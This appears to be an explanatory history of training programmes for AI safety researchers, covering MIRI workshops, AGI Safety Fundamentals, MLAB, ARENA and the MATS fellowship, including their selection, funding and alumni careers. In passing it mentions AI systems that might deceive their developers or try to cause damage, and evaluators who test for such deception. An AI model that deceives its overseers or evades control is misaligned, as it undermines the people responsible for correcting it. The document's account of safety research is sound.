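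### Workshops and camps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did mathematical research on how to make highly capable AI systems safe. In July 2015 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught techniques for clearer thinking, ran a three-week summer programme for MIRI. CFAR planned the programme at short notice and would go ahead only if it found at least 14 good participants. CFAR thought the programme would have been harder to fill a year earlier, before AI risk became more respectable among mathematicians.

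The second MIRI Summer Fellows Program lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, from undergraduates to assistant professors, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). It began with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by two days on MIRI's research agenda and three days of joint research. The last three days included forecasting practice and one-on-one meetings with MIRI researchers. The main purpose was to teach computer scientists problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions. MIRI also used the programme to find staff, because it could judge people better after weeks of working with them than from an interview. It had hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 group. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* advertised the fifth programme, held in August 2019.

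MIRI and CFAR added a shorter programme in February 2018. It had about nine workshops a year, eventually with about 15 participants each, so it could reach about 135 people a year, and MIRI and CFAR had to staff every workshop. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* gives the length as four days, but the 2019 advertisement for the summer programme gives it as five. The workshops combined thinking techniques with discussions of AI forecasts and possible research directions. MIRI sought participants from communities whose thinking it considered well suited to the problem, such as functional programmers, who write software in a style close to mathematics. It paid all costs, including flights from anywhere in the world. The last workshops were in late 2019 and early 2020, just before the pandemic.

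AI Safety Camp had no teachers. Linda Linsefors went to EA Global in London in November 2017 to look for people to do AI safety research with. She and four other volunteers organised a ten-day camp on Gran Canaria in April 2018. They received 32 applications and accepted 25 people, of whom 21 could come. Participants proposed research topics, formed five teams around the most popular ones and prepared online for about six weeks. The organisers wanted to make efficient use of the few experts who could train newcomers, and did not try to persuade anyone that AI safety mattered.

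The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, not counting the organisers' unpaid work and some items they paid for themselves. The organisers had hoped that at least three participants would find funding or a research job within a year, and they met that goal in less than a month. At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety. Many others were junior researchers or had already made up their minds, so the camp probably helped more people to start than it persuaded. The camp had no teachers, but the teams wanted advice, and many senior researchers were slow to answer emails. Most organisers were too exhausted to lead another camp soon, but some participants took over and planned the next one in Prague. The camp has continued since, and *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) lists the projects from its tenth edition.

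### A course without expert teachers

In 2020, newcomers to an AI safety reading group in Cambridge, England, could not follow the discussion and stopped coming, while experienced members had to keep explaining the same ideas. People usually told beginners elsewhere to read the Alignment Forum, a website of research posts that are not arranged for learners, or to speak to a researcher. But researchers had no time to explain the basics to everyone, and shy people were unlikely to ask.

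Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, offered to write a curriculum on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. From January to March 2021, he and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, each tested the course on five leaders of AI safety groups around the world, who could then lead discussions in later rounds. EA Cambridge, the local EA group, opened the second round to applicants everywhere that summer. Dewi Erwan, who ran the programme, expected about 50 applications, but more than 250 people applied and the course accepted 168.

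Ngo's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes the version that started in January 2022. After an optional introduction to machine learning, participants spent three weeks on why AGI might be dangerous, three on technical proposals for making it safe, and one on governance. Each week they read set texts for about two hours and then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six, led by a facilitator. Organisers grouped people with similar knowledge of machine learning and safety. Participants then had several weeks for a project of their own.

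The design saved expert time because an expert had to choose the readings only once. The facilitators needed to know the readings and keep the discussion going, but did not need to be researchers. In the summer of 2021 the organisers rated 11 of the 28 facilitators at the level of a computer science undergraduate. Another 13 had machine learning skills but no PhD, and only four had a PhD or professional experience in the subject. Facilitators could use a written guide and attend a one-hour training workshop. Five facilitators led two groups each, so there were 33 groups in total, and one expert would have needed almost 50 hours a week to lead them all.

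Before the third round, the organisers expected the number of facilitators with relevant expertise to limit how many people they could accept. They offered each facilitator $1,000. With five participants in a group, this came to $200 per participant, much less than the cost of flying someone to California for a workshop.

Some people already in the field doubted that anyone needed the course, because they had taught themselves from the original writings and thought serious newcomers could do the same. The organisers agreed that people who managed this might well make good researchers, but said that even very capable people lose time working out what to read. One participant said that without the course they would probably have spent another year or two reading papers now and then, and would have absorbed less.

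A set curriculum also influences what a whole cohort believes, so one author's omission affects more people than it would if they learned from scattered sources. An early participant wrote that, before taking the course, they had never considered that AGI might not pursue goals of its own. Ngo had since made the reading that raised this possibility optional, and the participant noticed that the required readings for that week now mostly assumed that AGI would have goals. Ngo agreed that the question was important and changed the readings.

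About 120 of the 168 participants in the summer 2021 course attended at least three-quarters of their discussions. The 83 who completed the final survey reported, on average, a 10% increase in their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety. If this means ten percentage points and the other participants changed as much, the course would lead to about 17 more such careers. If only the respondents changed, it would lead to about eight. Both estimates depend on participants' guesses about their own futures and their memories of what they thought before the course.

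Student groups could copy the course easily. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes how AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT turned it into eight two-hour meetings, with the reading done during the meetings. MIT students could still take a similar course in 2026, with eight weekly small-group meetings and no work in between (MIT AI Alignment, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026). BlueDot Impact, which spun out of EA Cambridge, took over the original course.

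### Engineering bootcamps

A graduate of the course could explain why an AI system might deceive its developers, but might not be able to train such a system. The organisers knew that eight weeks of part-time discussion could not teach machine learning, which takes weeks or months of full-time work. Many participants left wanting mentors, more practice and more concrete projects.

Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, designed its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) for people who needed the practice. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Redwood ran the first bootcamp over three weeks in January 2022 with Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports people working on AI risk. The two organisations planned to invite about 20 "technically talented effective altruists", according to *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp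 (MLAB) in Berkeley*, but 28 people took part. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood wrote the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy.

Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day and also had lectures and reading. They built small pieces of software themselves instead of reading papers or trying to reproduce entire studies. Shlegeris thought people learned faster this way because they found out sooner whether they had understood something. Applicants had to be strong programmers and comfortable with about a year of university-level applied maths.

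Redwood Research used the bootcamp to recruit, as MIRI had used its summer programme. In *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment*, Shlegeris reported that Redwood had hired three participants and three teaching assistants. A fourth participant turned down an offer from Redwood and took an EA job outside alignment. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, so three hires from the remaining nine or so is a good result. But Redwood had chosen the participants from a much larger pool of applicants, and some might have become good hires without the training. Redwood ran a second bootcamp in August 2022 and later said it had no plans for a third.

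The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) continued the approach in London. According to the *ARENA 2.0 Impact Report*, its organisers combined material from MLAB with a deep learning curriculum by alignment researcher Jacob Hilton and feedback from their own first round. The second round started in May 2023 and lasted six weeks, with at least 240 hours of study. *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* described the programme's mission as preparing people for full-time careers as AI safety research engineers. Participants shared offices with SERI MATS, a research fellowship, so they could meet people one step further along the pipeline.

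The *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* covers a later round of training, in September 2024. By the last day, four of the 33 participants had full-time AI safety jobs, and 24 were applying for such jobs or planned to. Many will have found work after this count.

### Course, training, research, job

The organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals saw their course as one step in a longer sequence. In 2021 they wrote that the field also needed more training in machine learning, such as MLAB. They also wanted more programmes like MATS, in which newcomers do research under an established researcher, to help people start real projects. They thought the field could do much more of this without taking up a lot of researchers' time.

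| Stage | What people were meant to learn | Who was meant to continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory course | The main arguments about AI risk and the main research agendas | People interested enough to read and attend every week |
| Skills training | How to build, train and examine machine learning systems | Strong programmers who wanted to work on alignment |
| Mentored research | How to choose a research question and make progress on it | People whose work impressed an experienced researcher |
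| Job or research grant | The methods and priorities of a particular team or project | People who could do useful work with little supervision |

Each stage usually required more resources per person than the one before. The course took about 30 hours, ARENA took 240, and a fellowship also required a mentor. Organisers could therefore use an earlier stage to decide who should get a place in a later one, and participants could use it to decide whether to continue. One person who had thought on and off about an AI safety career for five years concluded during the course that it was not for them. The organisers could count this as a success, since that person would not go on to take a place in a bootcamp or fellowship.

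Nobody had to go through every stage. A machine learning engineer could skip the bootcamp, for example. Shlegeris thought MLAB was also worthwhile for many people who did not plan to do technical alignment research long-term. The sequence suited technical researchers best, and the 2021 summer course had only three facilitators who focused on policy and governance.

The last stage could be a job, academic work or independent research. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* listed 13 organisations where the program's scholars might look for work, including Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. It also suggested that they might continue in academia, or do independent research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund. Grants let more people continue than the organisations could hire, but they also made the last stage depend on a few donors.

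### Todd's estimate of money and people

Donors had seemed unlikely to run short of money. In a July 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated that about $46 billion was committed to EA. He thought this sum had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, with much of the growth in 2020 and 2021. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the total. At 37%, the total would have grown by about $12 billion in the latest year, around 30 times what donors gave away.

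For several years after 2015, no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures appeared, and the number of people had a chance to catch up with the funding. Then donors' assets rose sharply in value. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, held shares in Facebook and in Asana, a software company that had recently gone public. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had gone into finance in order to donate, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Todd concluded that the funding surplus was now larger relative to the number of people than in 2015.

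In a talk that October, which became 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd warned that his figures could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the true total could have been anywhere from about $9 billion to $230 billion. Donors still held nearly all of this wealth, much of it in assets whose price could fall. Todd still argued that EA should be more ambitious.

His estimate suggested that the talent gap had widened, which made it easier to justify spending on recruitment, such as participants' flights and housing or the $22,000 that MATS scholars could receive from the Long-Term Future Fund across two stages of the programme. But MIRI and CFAR had been paying for flights since 2018, so the estimate cannot be the only reason for such spending. The estimate also combined people into a single total and did not address the shortage of managers.

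### FTX and the case for separate groups

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 when it could not repay its customers, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned, and some grantees never received money the fund had promised them. MATS had just suggested the fund to its scholars as a source of income. The collapse also removed one of the two reasons Todd had given for the return of the funding surplus.

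Open Philanthropy continued to fund training after the collapse. It supported ARENA three months afterwards, in February 2023, and later recommended another £100,000. But organisers now had fewer places to apply, and the field was exposed to the mistakes of its one dominant funder.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and in 2023 AI risk became a subject for newspapers and governments. Some critics had feared that AGI Safety Fundamentals would draw attention to AGI and inspire people to build it. The course's organisers now thought any extra attention it drew would matter little, since everyone had heard of AGI. Recruiters could also find many more people who were worried about AI but had no connection to EA.

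These changes strengthened the case for AI safety groups separate from EA groups. A computer scientist worried about AI could join one without first sitting through discussions of charity and animal welfare. After FTX, some people would also have been wary of joining anything linked to EA. One organiser of student groups in Boston expected much of the most useful work to happen in governments and other institutions outside EA. He hoped that wider concern would bring new funders, making conformity and groupthink less likely. He said the AI safety group at MIT had grown quickly after he and others emailed the whole student body, gave talks, met people individually and copied much of Harvard's programme.

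The same organiser viewed EA groups more favourably by the end of 2023. He was surprised by how many of the people most involved in his AI safety group either came from EA or joined it later, and he thought EA was unusually good at getting people to act on their beliefs. But he and his colleagues had come from EA themselves and may have attracted people like them, which weakens this evidence. He also argued that if governments took up the mainstream risks of AI, EA groups could still produce people to work on subjects that few others cared about, such as whether AI systems might have morally important experiences.

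80,000 Hours later made AI its focus, but its web programme director still argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that the organisation should teach EA's ideas and encourage readers to join the community. The member-first argument about flexibility also applies within AI safety, because the most useful work there may change. But many AI safety jobs, such as security engineering at an AI company, require no grounding in EA.

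The head of groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism thought organisers should choose which kind of group to run partly by what they were good at, and that someone convinced that AI safety is important need not run an AI safety group. She also accepted that people could enter the field without going through EA. Separate AI safety groups seem better for an organiser who wants to recruit engineers or officials already worried about AI. EA groups are easier to justify for students who have not yet chosen a problem to work on.

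### Did the pipeline work unusually well?

By 2025, people who worried about other consequences of AI wanted to copy the AI safety pipeline. In *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, Acelas (2025) called the EA and AI safety community "remarkably successful" at recruiting people and putting them to work. He divided its history into three periods. Before 2016, writers such as Nick Bostrom explained why the problem mattered and what people could do about it. From about 2016 to 2021, the first people to work on it gained skills, built organisations and learned to run programmes. From 2022, when AI attracted wide attention, they were ready to train many more.

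A reader replied that the claim was false because the alignment community still had well under 1,000 people worldwide. Acelas answered that the study of AI sentience probably had fewer than 100 and that he would be delighted if it grew to 1,000. The reader was comparing the alignment field with the size of the problem, while Acelas was comparing it with other new fields. Neither had an estimate of how many people would have joined without the pipeline.

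*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the funder's surveys and conversations suggested past programmes had large and predictable effects on people who now work on AI safety. Like Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, this evidence comes only from people who stayed, and the funder had supported many of the programmes.

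In the third period Acelas describes, new programmes opened just as ChatGPT made AI famous and companies expanded their safety teams, so the field would have grown to some extent even with much worse courses. Still, a newcomer in 2023 could find a curriculum and a bootcamp that had not existed three years earlier, and MIRI and Redwood had both hired people they first met through their programmes.

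The pipeline's record is strongest on training people who were already interested. Most people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals had read a book or several blog posts on the subject before they applied, and its organisers thought courses alone were unlikely to create interest. Years of writing and EA outreach had produced more would-be researchers than the old reading groups could handle. A course on AI sentience modelled on AGI Safety Fundamentals could have good readings and willing facilitators but not enough applicants, if few people yet want to work on the subject.

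## Mentored research fellowships as the middle stage, 2021 to 2026

Finishing a reading course such as AGI Safety Fundamentals gave employers little evidence of someone's research ability. Researchers have to pick a question nobody has answered, notice when an experiment is uninformative, and decide what to try next. The course gave little practice at this beyond a short project. Employers found research ability hard to judge even with much better evidence, as Open Philanthropy's long trials of research analysts had shown.

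A mentored research fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid programme in which newcomers do a research project under an established researcher. Fellows get supervised practice and usually leave with a public paper or post, a mentor who can vouch for them, and acquaintances at organisations that hire. MATS, the fellowship with the fullest public record, cites the example of a summer 2023 fellow who worked under Evan Hubinger. Her paper on steering a language model won an award at a leading conference, and she joined Anthropic, where Hubinger works. She has since mentored newcomers.

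Alumni report all of these benefits. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, the most common answers to how the programme had helped were better research or technical skills (32 mentions), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21).

### Who chooses the mentors

MATS began in late 2021 at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group, with Hubinger as its only mentor. MATS originally stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, and most fellows do work that is more practical than theory.

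MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they ask others to judge the research. In *MATS mentor selection* (2025), Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd describe a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisers, who pick mentors, who pick fellows, who often pick their own projects. Kidd is one of MATS's two executive directors.

For the winter of 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take 80. To choose among them, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 agreed. The advisers came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, think tanks and grantmakers. Each rated the applicants in the fields they knew from 1 to 10 and suggested how many fellows each applicant should have. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to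 keep the research varied. It also accepted one late applicant who was very prominent in the field.

A commenter asked MATS to name the advisers, objecting that outsiders could not check this system using only statistics about the advisers' fields. MATS had kept the list private so that advisers would rate candidates honestly. It later named ten of the twelve, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind. Several advisers also mentor for MATS. They had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored their ratings of themselves, but a small group of established researchers still had a large say in which research got new people.

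### How MATS selects fellows

In 2022, mentors did most of the selecting for MATS. According to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, MATS asked each mentor to write application questions that would be enough to identify people they would gladly supervise. Applicants answered a separate set of questions for each mentor they wanted to work with.

MATS replaced this with a central review in summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied. As MATS describes it, a language model first removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, the formula was:

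score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical mark made up 35% of the total. Half of it was for machine learning engineering, 30% for other software engineering and 20% for mathematics, so mathematics counted for 7% of the total. MATS left the research mark unchanged if an applicant's experience was directly relevant, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. About 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors, and MATS made about 120 offers.

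If a physicist scores 9 out of 10 for research but MATS judges the work distant, the score falls to 5.4, below that of a machine learning student who scored 6. MATS advertises for talented people whom other programmes overlook, but this rule works against some of them. One reason for the rule is that a mentor with only twelve weeks may get further with someone who already knows the tools.

The round for winter 2027 adds standard tests for the empirical track, including a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants who pass the central review then rank the research streams they want to join, each of which consists of one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set their own tests, and rank the candidates. MATS uses both sets of rankings to match candidates with streams. Mentors have much less to read this way, but they can no longer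 choose an unusual candidate whom the central review has rejected.

### The research phase

The first full cohort, in MATS's *Summer 2022* programme, spent several weeks studying one research agenda online, at about ten hours a week, and then did eight weeks of research in Berkeley. In 2023 MATS still required the knowledge taught in AGI Safety Fundamentals. By 2026 it had dropped that requirement, so the course was no longer a formal step towards the fellowship.

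Fellows now work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, most of them in Berkeley and some in London. MATS's *Autumn 2026* promises at least one hour a week with a mentor. Over 12 weeks, that is at least 12 hours of meetings for 480 hours of the fellow's work. Mentors also answer messages and comment on drafts, and some meet their fellows more often, but the ratio explains why a busy researcher might agree to take part.

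Streams differ most in who chooses the project. In MATS's *Summer 2026* programme, the mentors of a stream on defensive cybersecurity tests set the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI, aimed to agree on a topic with each fellow by the second week. The largest stream opened with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows tried some out for about a week and then stated their preferences. The researcher who had pitched a project became its main mentor.

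All fellows submit a research plan around the middle of the programme and, at the end, present their work at a symposium for the wider field. In 2023 the plan had to name the danger the fellow was trying to prevent and explain how the project would help. Some alumni complained that writing the plan and preparing a talk took time away from research.

MATS also employs people to help with problems that mentors have no time for. In its Winter 2023 programme, it introduced a Scholar Support team that coached fellows who were stuck. MATS kept this coaching separate from evaluation so that fellows would raise problems they might hide from a mentor. In the Winter 2024 programme, MATS replaced the coaches with research managers, who checked in with fellows every week and gave mentors structured reports. Mentors hear about stalled projects sooner this way, but struggling fellows may be less frank.

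For winter 2027, fellows receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing, food and travel. In summer 2023, the stipend was $4,800 a month. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 30% of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Future applicants may be less willing to do so, since people who could not afford to work unpaid may never have applied.

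### The extension

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that fellows saw a lack of mentorship and collaborators as a much smaller obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the programme than at the start. But three months is a short time for research, and more than 60% still named their publication record as an obstacle at the end. More fellows also worried about funding than before.

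MATS therefore lets fellows apply to continue. The extension lasted four months in 2023 and now lasts six to twelve. *Applying to MATS* (2026) explains that the decision rests on the mentor's endorsement and on a review of the two milestones in which neither side knows the other's identity. About 75% of fellows continue. If they stay for six months on average, the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time people spend at MATS:

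(0.75 × 26 weeks) ÷ (12 weeks + 0.75 × 26 weeks) = 62%

In 2023 Kidd gave another reason for the extension: two months could be too short to identify a promising researcher. This matches Open Philanthropy's experience of hiring analysts. But MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply to continue, so most of the selection happens at admission. The extension does more to give people time to finish papers and meet employers than to select them. In 2024, some fellows spent it at a shared office in London where safety organisations gave regular talks. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* also describes a visit to Google DeepMind, where they could discuss their projects with senior safety researchers.

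### Growth from 2022 to 2026

MATS became an independent nonprofit in summer 2024. Its cohort that summer had about 90 fellows, according to MATS's profile of Paul Rapoport, who was one of them. The cohort was almost three times the size of the one two years earlier.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
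| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of fellows roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentors grew about fourteenfold. Part of the difference comes from co-mentoring, in which several researchers share responsibility for a project. MATS distributes fellows unevenly among mentors. In winter 2024–25 the average mentor had two fellows, but the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, because mentors with large groups account for more of the fellows.

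A shortage of mentors did not obviously limit growth that winter, since mentors had asked for nearly three times as many fellows as MATS planned to admit. For the Summer 2025 programme, 115 researchers applied to mentor and 57 did. But MATS could not always fill its places. In 2024, some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and MATS did not recruit enough replacements in time, so it fell three short of its target of 80.

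In 2026 MATS went from two cohorts a year to three. The first autumn cohort began on 28 September, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced new tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

### What became of the alumni

In 2024, MATS reported on the careers of alumni of its first four cohorts, 72 of whom (46%) had responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control (research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they try to), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

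Together that is 78% of respondents, or about 56 people. The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni. The true share still in the field would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were, and 90% if all of them were. Alumni with a safety job probably had more reason to reply, so the true share is likely below 78%, but the survey data are not enough to estimate how far below.

Independent research is also less secure than a job. One of the alumni had been applying for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. But 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. About two-thirds had published alignment research, most often on the forum LessWrong.

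Fellows valued their peers at least as much as their mentorship. In the survey, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Mentors with little time or experience helped least. Newcomers may therefore gain a good deal just from working in the same building as their peers for three months, which would be cheaper to provide than a mentor. But good peers may also come because of the mentors.

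Later figures look similar. MATS put the share of alumni working in AI safety or security at about 80% in January 2026, and now gives 75% for those who took part before 2026. The 2025 survey was still subject to nonresponse bias, and MATS warned that its respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger gap in these figures. MATS selects people with strong records who already want to work on AI safety, and many of them would have found a way in without it. Kidd has described the alternative for junior researchers as getting a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping that a mentor answers their emails. He noted that many rejected applicants were very skilled and had no better option than MATS. These applicants would make a good comparison group. Mentors rank their applicants, so MATS could follow the people just above and just below the cutoff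 and compare their careers. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, but people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

The share of alumni working in the field may also be the wrong thing to count, because a few people may account for most of MATS's impact. In the discussion under *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a staff member thought it plausible that one to five people accounted for most of that cohort's impact. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in the winter of 2022–23, founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and one respondent said Apollo would not exist without MATS.

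### Fellowships that made other trade-offs

MATS requires people to move and give up their other work for three months. Participants in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) instead work remotely and part-time with a mentor, usually for about three months, so a student can take part during term and an engineer can keep a job. Someone who spends ten hours a week on SPAR for twelve weeks puts in 120 hours, a quarter of a MATS fellow's time. SPAR participants also miss the daily contact with peers that MATS alumni rated so highly. But SPAR can reach people who live far from Berkeley and London, and they can find out whether they like research before they move or give up other work. Some participants have gone on to MATS.

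The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, runs three-month fellowships in policy research in summer and winter. A fellow might study how a government could inspect data centres, or what a company should have to report after an accident. Policy research needs less computing than technical research, but its results are harder to test. Policy fellows can't test a proposal on a benchmark, as technical fellows can test a method, so they have to persuade readers that it is sound and that officials could carry it out. A supervisor's judgement and contacts probably matter even more for them than for technical fellows.

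Nora Ammann, who had helped organise the Geneva EA group, co-founded PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The programme pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and philosophy with AI safety mentors for a summer. An ecologist, for instance, may know useful things about how competing agents reach a stable balance. That experience would probably count as distant under MATS's 2026 formula, but PIBBSS chose people because of it. The drawback is that fellows must spend part of a short programme learning what AI safety researchers already know, and their ideas may not fit any existing team.

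Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where several safety organisations have desks, started the Astra Fellowship in early 2024. Like MATS, it pairs fellows with experienced researchers. Its main advantage is the shared building, where fellows have lunch with people from organisations that may be hiring. This makes informal references easy to get, but also favours people who can move to Berkeley and make a good impression socially.

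### The laboratories' own fellowships

AI companies had supplied mentors to these programmes for years before they started their own. Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows Program in late 2024. As reported in May 2026, it lasts four months, pays $3,850 a week in the United States and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to roughly $66,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing for each fellow, excluding mentors' time.

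Few nonprofits could match Anthropic's terms. MATS pays its winter 2027 fellows about $1,600 a week, though it also houses and feeds them. A company that runs its own fellowship also sees possible recruits work for four months, so it does not have to rely on another organisation's reference, whereas rival employers see only the published paper.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so nobody can yet know what its fellows will go on to do.

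Company and independent fellowships can overlap. In autumn 2026, MATS has an Anthropic stream whose mentors share one application and one set of tools. Fellows in this stream get housing and a research manager from MATS and work on an Anthropic employee's project. MATS notes that people from the stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

### Whose research agendas?

In 2023, critics accused AI safety programmes of growing the field too fast. They feared that newcomers would find too few jobs, that some would end up making AI more powerful, and that many would adopt their mentors' opinions uncritically. Kidd responded for MATS in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). He pointed out that three teams started by alumni were already taking people on, which helped with the shortage of jobs. He also counted it as a success if someone returned to a university and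 did more work relevant to alignment.

The worry about opinions is partly justified, because fellows depend on their mentors for advice, references and a place in the extension. Nanda has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, almost as many as the entire winter 2023–24 cohort. If he is wrong about which problems matter, many people's first projects will be on the wrong problems.

Kidd replied that fellows spent far more time with one another than with their mentors. MATS mixed people from different streams in its housing and discussion groups, and invited speakers who disagreed. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor thinks without taking the mentor's thinking on trust. Several fellows had changed mentors when their interests diverged.

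These measures come after the most important choice, which is who gets to be a mentor. The results for winter 2024–25 show how much that choice can change the mix of research:

| Track | Would-be mentors | Accepted | Share accepted | Fellows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do) | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
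| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency (theory of how agents behave and cooperate) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability (study of models' internal workings) | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. The advisers do not seem to have simply favoured their own subjects, since as many of them worked on interpretability as on control. A year earlier, 52% of fellows' final presentations had featured interpretability, so the choice of mentors made the cohort more varied in this respect. Someone who thinks the advisers were wrong about control could find the same table worrying. The table would also omit any research idea that had no established advocate.

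MATS fellows generally liked the idea of working at a government AI safety institute but preferred to continue their current research. One commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* objected that MATS treated these preferences as fixed, although they depended on whom it had admitted. The commenter argued that MATS could do more good by choosing people who wanted to work in government, because AI companies already found it much easier than governments to attract and pay technical talent.

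### Do fellowships feed capabilities work?

The other objection is that a programme that teaches people to experiment on language models also prepares them to build better ones, which people in the field call capabilities work. Kidd thought MATS would lead few fellows into it. Most were already graduate students in technical subjects and would probably have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. MATS advertised mainly to people already worried about AI risk. It also paid significantly less than an industry internship, which helped keep out people who mainly wanted a well-paid start in AI.

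He also estimated that one more typical MATS fellow in safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left and much capabilities work was pointless. He concluded that even a cohort that produced between one and five capabilities researchers would do far more good than harm.

The conclusion depends on how many fellows MATS adds to the field. In a hypothetical cohort of 60, five go into capabilities work because of the programme. If the other 55 would never have worked on safety without it, they offset 275 to 550 typical capabilities researchers, at five to ten each, and the five make little difference. If 45 of the 55 would have worked on safety anyway, the other ten offset only 50 to 100. The programme then does net harm if each of the five speeds up AI as much as 10 to 20 typical capabilities researchers.

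That figure is not absurd for someone who helps train a leading company's largest models. Kidd's typical researcher might have been working on image generation. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three people from the first four cohorts who reported capabilities work. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a new model, and one of those two described the job as alignment and pretraining. The third worked with start-ups that were meant to improve safety.

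The three alumni in capabilities jobs were about 4% of those who answered once late replies are included, which supports Kidd's belief that few fellows go this way. However, alumni in these jobs may have been less willing to reply. The survey also mostly counted people on AI companies' safety teams as working on alignment. A critic who thinks such teams mainly help companies release products sooner would count many of them as working on capabilities.

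One of Kidd's safeguards was low pay, which discouraged applicants who cared more about a career in AI than about its risks. The company fellowships have weakened this safeguard by paying $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 over a full year. Anthropic has to identify such applicants through its selection process instead, and it has less reason than MATS to mind if a good researcher later moves to a different team at the company.

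## What AI safety employers said they lacked, 2023 to 2025

MATS mentors and employers might want different people, because a mentor chooses someone to supervise for three months, while an employer may have to find work for them for years. By 2024, MATS thought the field had grown too large for a few individuals to judge employers' needs by intuition. That winter and spring it interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts, and published the results as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024).

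### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MATS began the project to check a claim it kept hearing, that AI safety was mainly short of people to lead research. The interviews lasted 30 minutes to two hours. MATS promised anonymity and published only its own summary, so readers cannot tell how many of the 31 interviewees held a given view.

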